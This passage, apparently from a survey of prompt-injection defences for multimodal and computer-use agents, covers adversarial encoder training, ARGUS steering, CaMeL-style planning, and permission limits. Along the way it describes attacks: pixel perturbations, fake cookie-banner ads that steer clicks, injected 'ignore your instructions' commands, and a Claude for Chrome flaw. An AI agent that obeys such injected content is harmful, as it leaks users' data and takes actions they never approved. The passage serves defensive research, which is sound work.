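Here f₀ is the original encoder, f_θ is the one being trained, and δ is a perturbation within the budget ε. At each step, the training program searches for the perturbation that moves the encoder's output furthest from the original, then adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. The language model behind the encoder can stay unchanged, because clean pictures should still produce nearly the same vectors.

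In the UniTok tests described earlier, training of this kind recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to attacks but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 4 points. That tradeoff is worthwhile for an agent under frequent attack, but not if only one picture in 10,000 is malicious and every error matters equally.

The protection also weakens as the budget grows. Tramèr describes adversarial training as the only practical defence against perturbations to have lasted, and lists results for classifiers trained this way. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the best classifier had a robust accuracy of 85% at 2/255, 79% at 4/255, 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, another had 55% at 1/255 and 30% at 5/255. Newer models may do better, but a website could easily contain perturbations larger than those used in training.

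A robust encoder doesn't stop typographic injections, because it is meant to recognise text in images. Resisting these injections requires changing how the language model handles that text.

### Training or steering a model to follow the user

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *ARGUS* that a model's internal activations reveal whose instruction it is following. They gave models images, videos and recordings containing an injected instruction, and completed each example with two different responses, one answering the user and one answering the attacker. A linear classifier, called a probe, could tell the two apart from the activations with nearly perfect accuracy in most layers.

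The probe also gives a direction in which to push the activations. If a is a layer's activation vector and v the direction towards following the user, steering replaces a with

a + αv.

A larger α stops more injections but eventually makes the answers worse. Several directions separate the two behaviours, and some damage the answers more than others. ARGUS searches for a combination that keeps the user's answer likely.

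At run time, ARGUS first uses a probe to check whether the input contains an injection, and leaves clean inputs unchanged. If the probe finds one, ARGUS steers the first word of the answer with a fixed strength and each later word only as much as necessary. A final probe replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker's instructions. On images, leaving out this last check raised the attack success rate from 0.1% to 4.3%.

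The table compares ARGUS with other defences on Qwen2-VL-7B for images and Kimi-Audio-7B for recordings. The trained models had learned to follow the user's instruction over an injected one.

| Defence | Images: attack success | Images: clean accuracy | Recordings: attack success | Recordings: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 49.6% | 12.6% | 65.7% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 10.7% | 42.7% | 27.9% | 63.8% |
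| Random noise | 7.6% | 46.8% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Erasing the instruction with an editing model | 0.0% | 49.3% | – | – |
| Training | 2.3% | 40.7% | 1.4% | 60.9% |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 49.6% | 0.0% | 65.7% |

Training the model lowered its accuracy on clean images by almost 9 points, while ARGUS caused no measurable loss and added only a few milliseconds. The warning made the audio model more than twice as likely to obey the attacker, possibly by drawing attention to the injected instruction.

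The editing model is a filter, and on images it did slightly better than ARGUS, though it took about 13 seconds per image. The test suited it because the injected words were in a white block attached to the side of the picture, so the model could remove them without changing anything the user had asked about.

The test also favoured ARGUS, because every attack told the model to ignore its other instructions and print a random string. Lu and colleagues trained the probes on different injections, so the probes did generalise, but the study didn't include attacks designed to evade them. An attacker with the model's weights could try to compute a perturbation that gets past the probes and still changes the answer. A perturbation like PRAC's, which makes one product more attractive, may not register as an instruction. ARGUS also works only with models that the operator runs, because the operator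 has to read and alter the model's activations.

### Planning before the agent sees the screen

Steering makes a model less likely to obey the attacker. A stricter approach keeps untrusted material away from the part of the agent that chooses actions. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one such design, CaMeL, for text agents in 2025. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program. A separate, quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values to the program, but it can't change the program's steps.

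This is harder with a computer screen, because an agent normally decides where to click after looking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL by having the planner prepare for what might be on the screen. A plan might use the quarantined vision model to describe the page, then check whether a cookie banner is visible and click a button only if it is. The check returns only true or false, which selects a branch the planner wrote in advance.

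These plans averaged 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for text agents on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

In return, the agent has control-flow integrity, a guarantee that it performs only steps in the plan. If a web page contains an instruction to email the user's passwords and the plan has no such step, the agent doesn't send the email. The guarantee doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it also holds for attacks nobody has thought of.

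Agents using the design complete far fewer tasks. Foerster and colleagues report that it retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. The figure comes from 109 tasks that an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. The protected agent solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts. On a single attempt, it solved 31, or 28.4%. To get the higher figure in practice, the operator would need a way to pick the successful plan without carrying out failed plans whose effects can't be undone.

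The reported 19% improvement for a small model should also be read with care. UI-TARS, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 24.4% unprotected and 29.0% with the new design, but the protected version had three attempts. Both scores also include 30 tasks that count as solved by default. On the other 339 tasks, the protected agent solved 15.0% on one attempt, compared with about 18% for the unprotected one. That loss is small, partly because a much stronger model wrote the plans. Performance depended mainly on the planner, so better planners should reduce the loss.

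### Attacks that stay inside the plan

An attacker who can't add steps to an agent's plan may still influence which branch the agent takes or where it clicks. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The agent follows its plan to find and close the cookie banner, but the vision model returns the advertisement's position, so the click opens the attacker's website.

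A check against the page's code stopped this attack when the banners were simple, because the code labelled them as advertisements. The check failed when the attacker could write the banner's code. In another attack, the researchers perturbed an advertisement's pixels so that the vision model gave a plausible explanation but the wrong coordinates. That attack got past a second model that compared the answer with the screenshot, even at a setting strict enough to cause many false alarms.

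The guarantee is weaker for computer use than for text agents because a click has no fixed meaning. A tool called "send email" always sends email, so an operator can set a rule for who may receive it, but a click at particular coordinates might close a window or delete a file. For this reason, Foerster and colleagues left out the rules about where data may go that CaMeL includes for text agents.

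Some attacks still become much harder. An attacker can fake a cookie banner with one wrong answer from the vision model, but redirecting a bank transfer may take several wrong answers that fit one particular plan. The attacker can still alter the amounts and account numbers that the vision model reads, and a perturbation that changes one digit doesn't need a new branch in the plan.

### Published attack rates

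Laboratories have begun to publish how often prompt injection works on their agents, and the rates depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

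If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time. The measured rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, so some tasks must be much harder to attack than others. An operator would learn more from the success rate for each kind of task than from the average.

Newer models do far better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Opus 5 in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on browser agents using the model succeeded in 129 scenarios. On a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the models that followed in September, describes further improvement against injections in material the agent reads.

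This is real progress, and it may protect some agents better than any filter in front of them. But even if the 129 scenarios were independent, a true attack success rate of up to 2.3% could plausibly have produced no successes. Fifteen attempts is also few. In *Repeat-After-Me*, a typical successful search against Claude Opus 4.7 took hundreds of queries. The figures aren't directly comparable, because that was an older model in a different test, but a patient attacker can achieve more than a short test suggests.

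### Permissions and confirmation

An operator can also limit the damage a successful attack can do. An agent without access to email can't leak emails, whatever instructions an image contains. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time and the agent can spend $5,000. Lowering the spending limit to $50 cuts the largest expected loss per attack from $100 to $1. A filter would have to cut the success rate to 0.02% to achieve the same reduction, and the operator would have to test it on tens of thousands of attacks to confirm that rate.

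Limits on what an agent can do work best when ordinary software enforces them outside the model. An agent that compares prices needs a browser but no saved payment card, and one that files invoices may need to read a folder but not to delete from it. These limits apply equally to attacks that use words, perturbations or hidden speech, because they don't depend on how the attacker got control.

When an agent has to be able to take an action, the software can ask the user to confirm it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could fake the click that starts one of nine built-in tasks and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical when the user had turned on "Act without asking", because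 the assistant then read the data silently. The flaw also shows how a confirmation step can fail, because the software never checked that the click came from a person.

If the agent has misread an account number, its own summary of the payment will repeat the mistake, so the confirmation should show the user the number that the bank is about to receive. The user also needs something to compare it with, such as a saved list of payees. CaMeL lets the user approve a whole plan before the agent looks at the screen. This protects the user from being misled by the page, but the plan can't show an account number that the agent hasn't read yet.

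User confirmation does little against attacks like PRAC, because the result looks like a normal purchase. The user would have to see the other products on the page to notice that one was cheaper. If the agent asks for approval at every step of a 20-step task, the user may stop reading the requests. It is better to ask only before payments, messages, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo.
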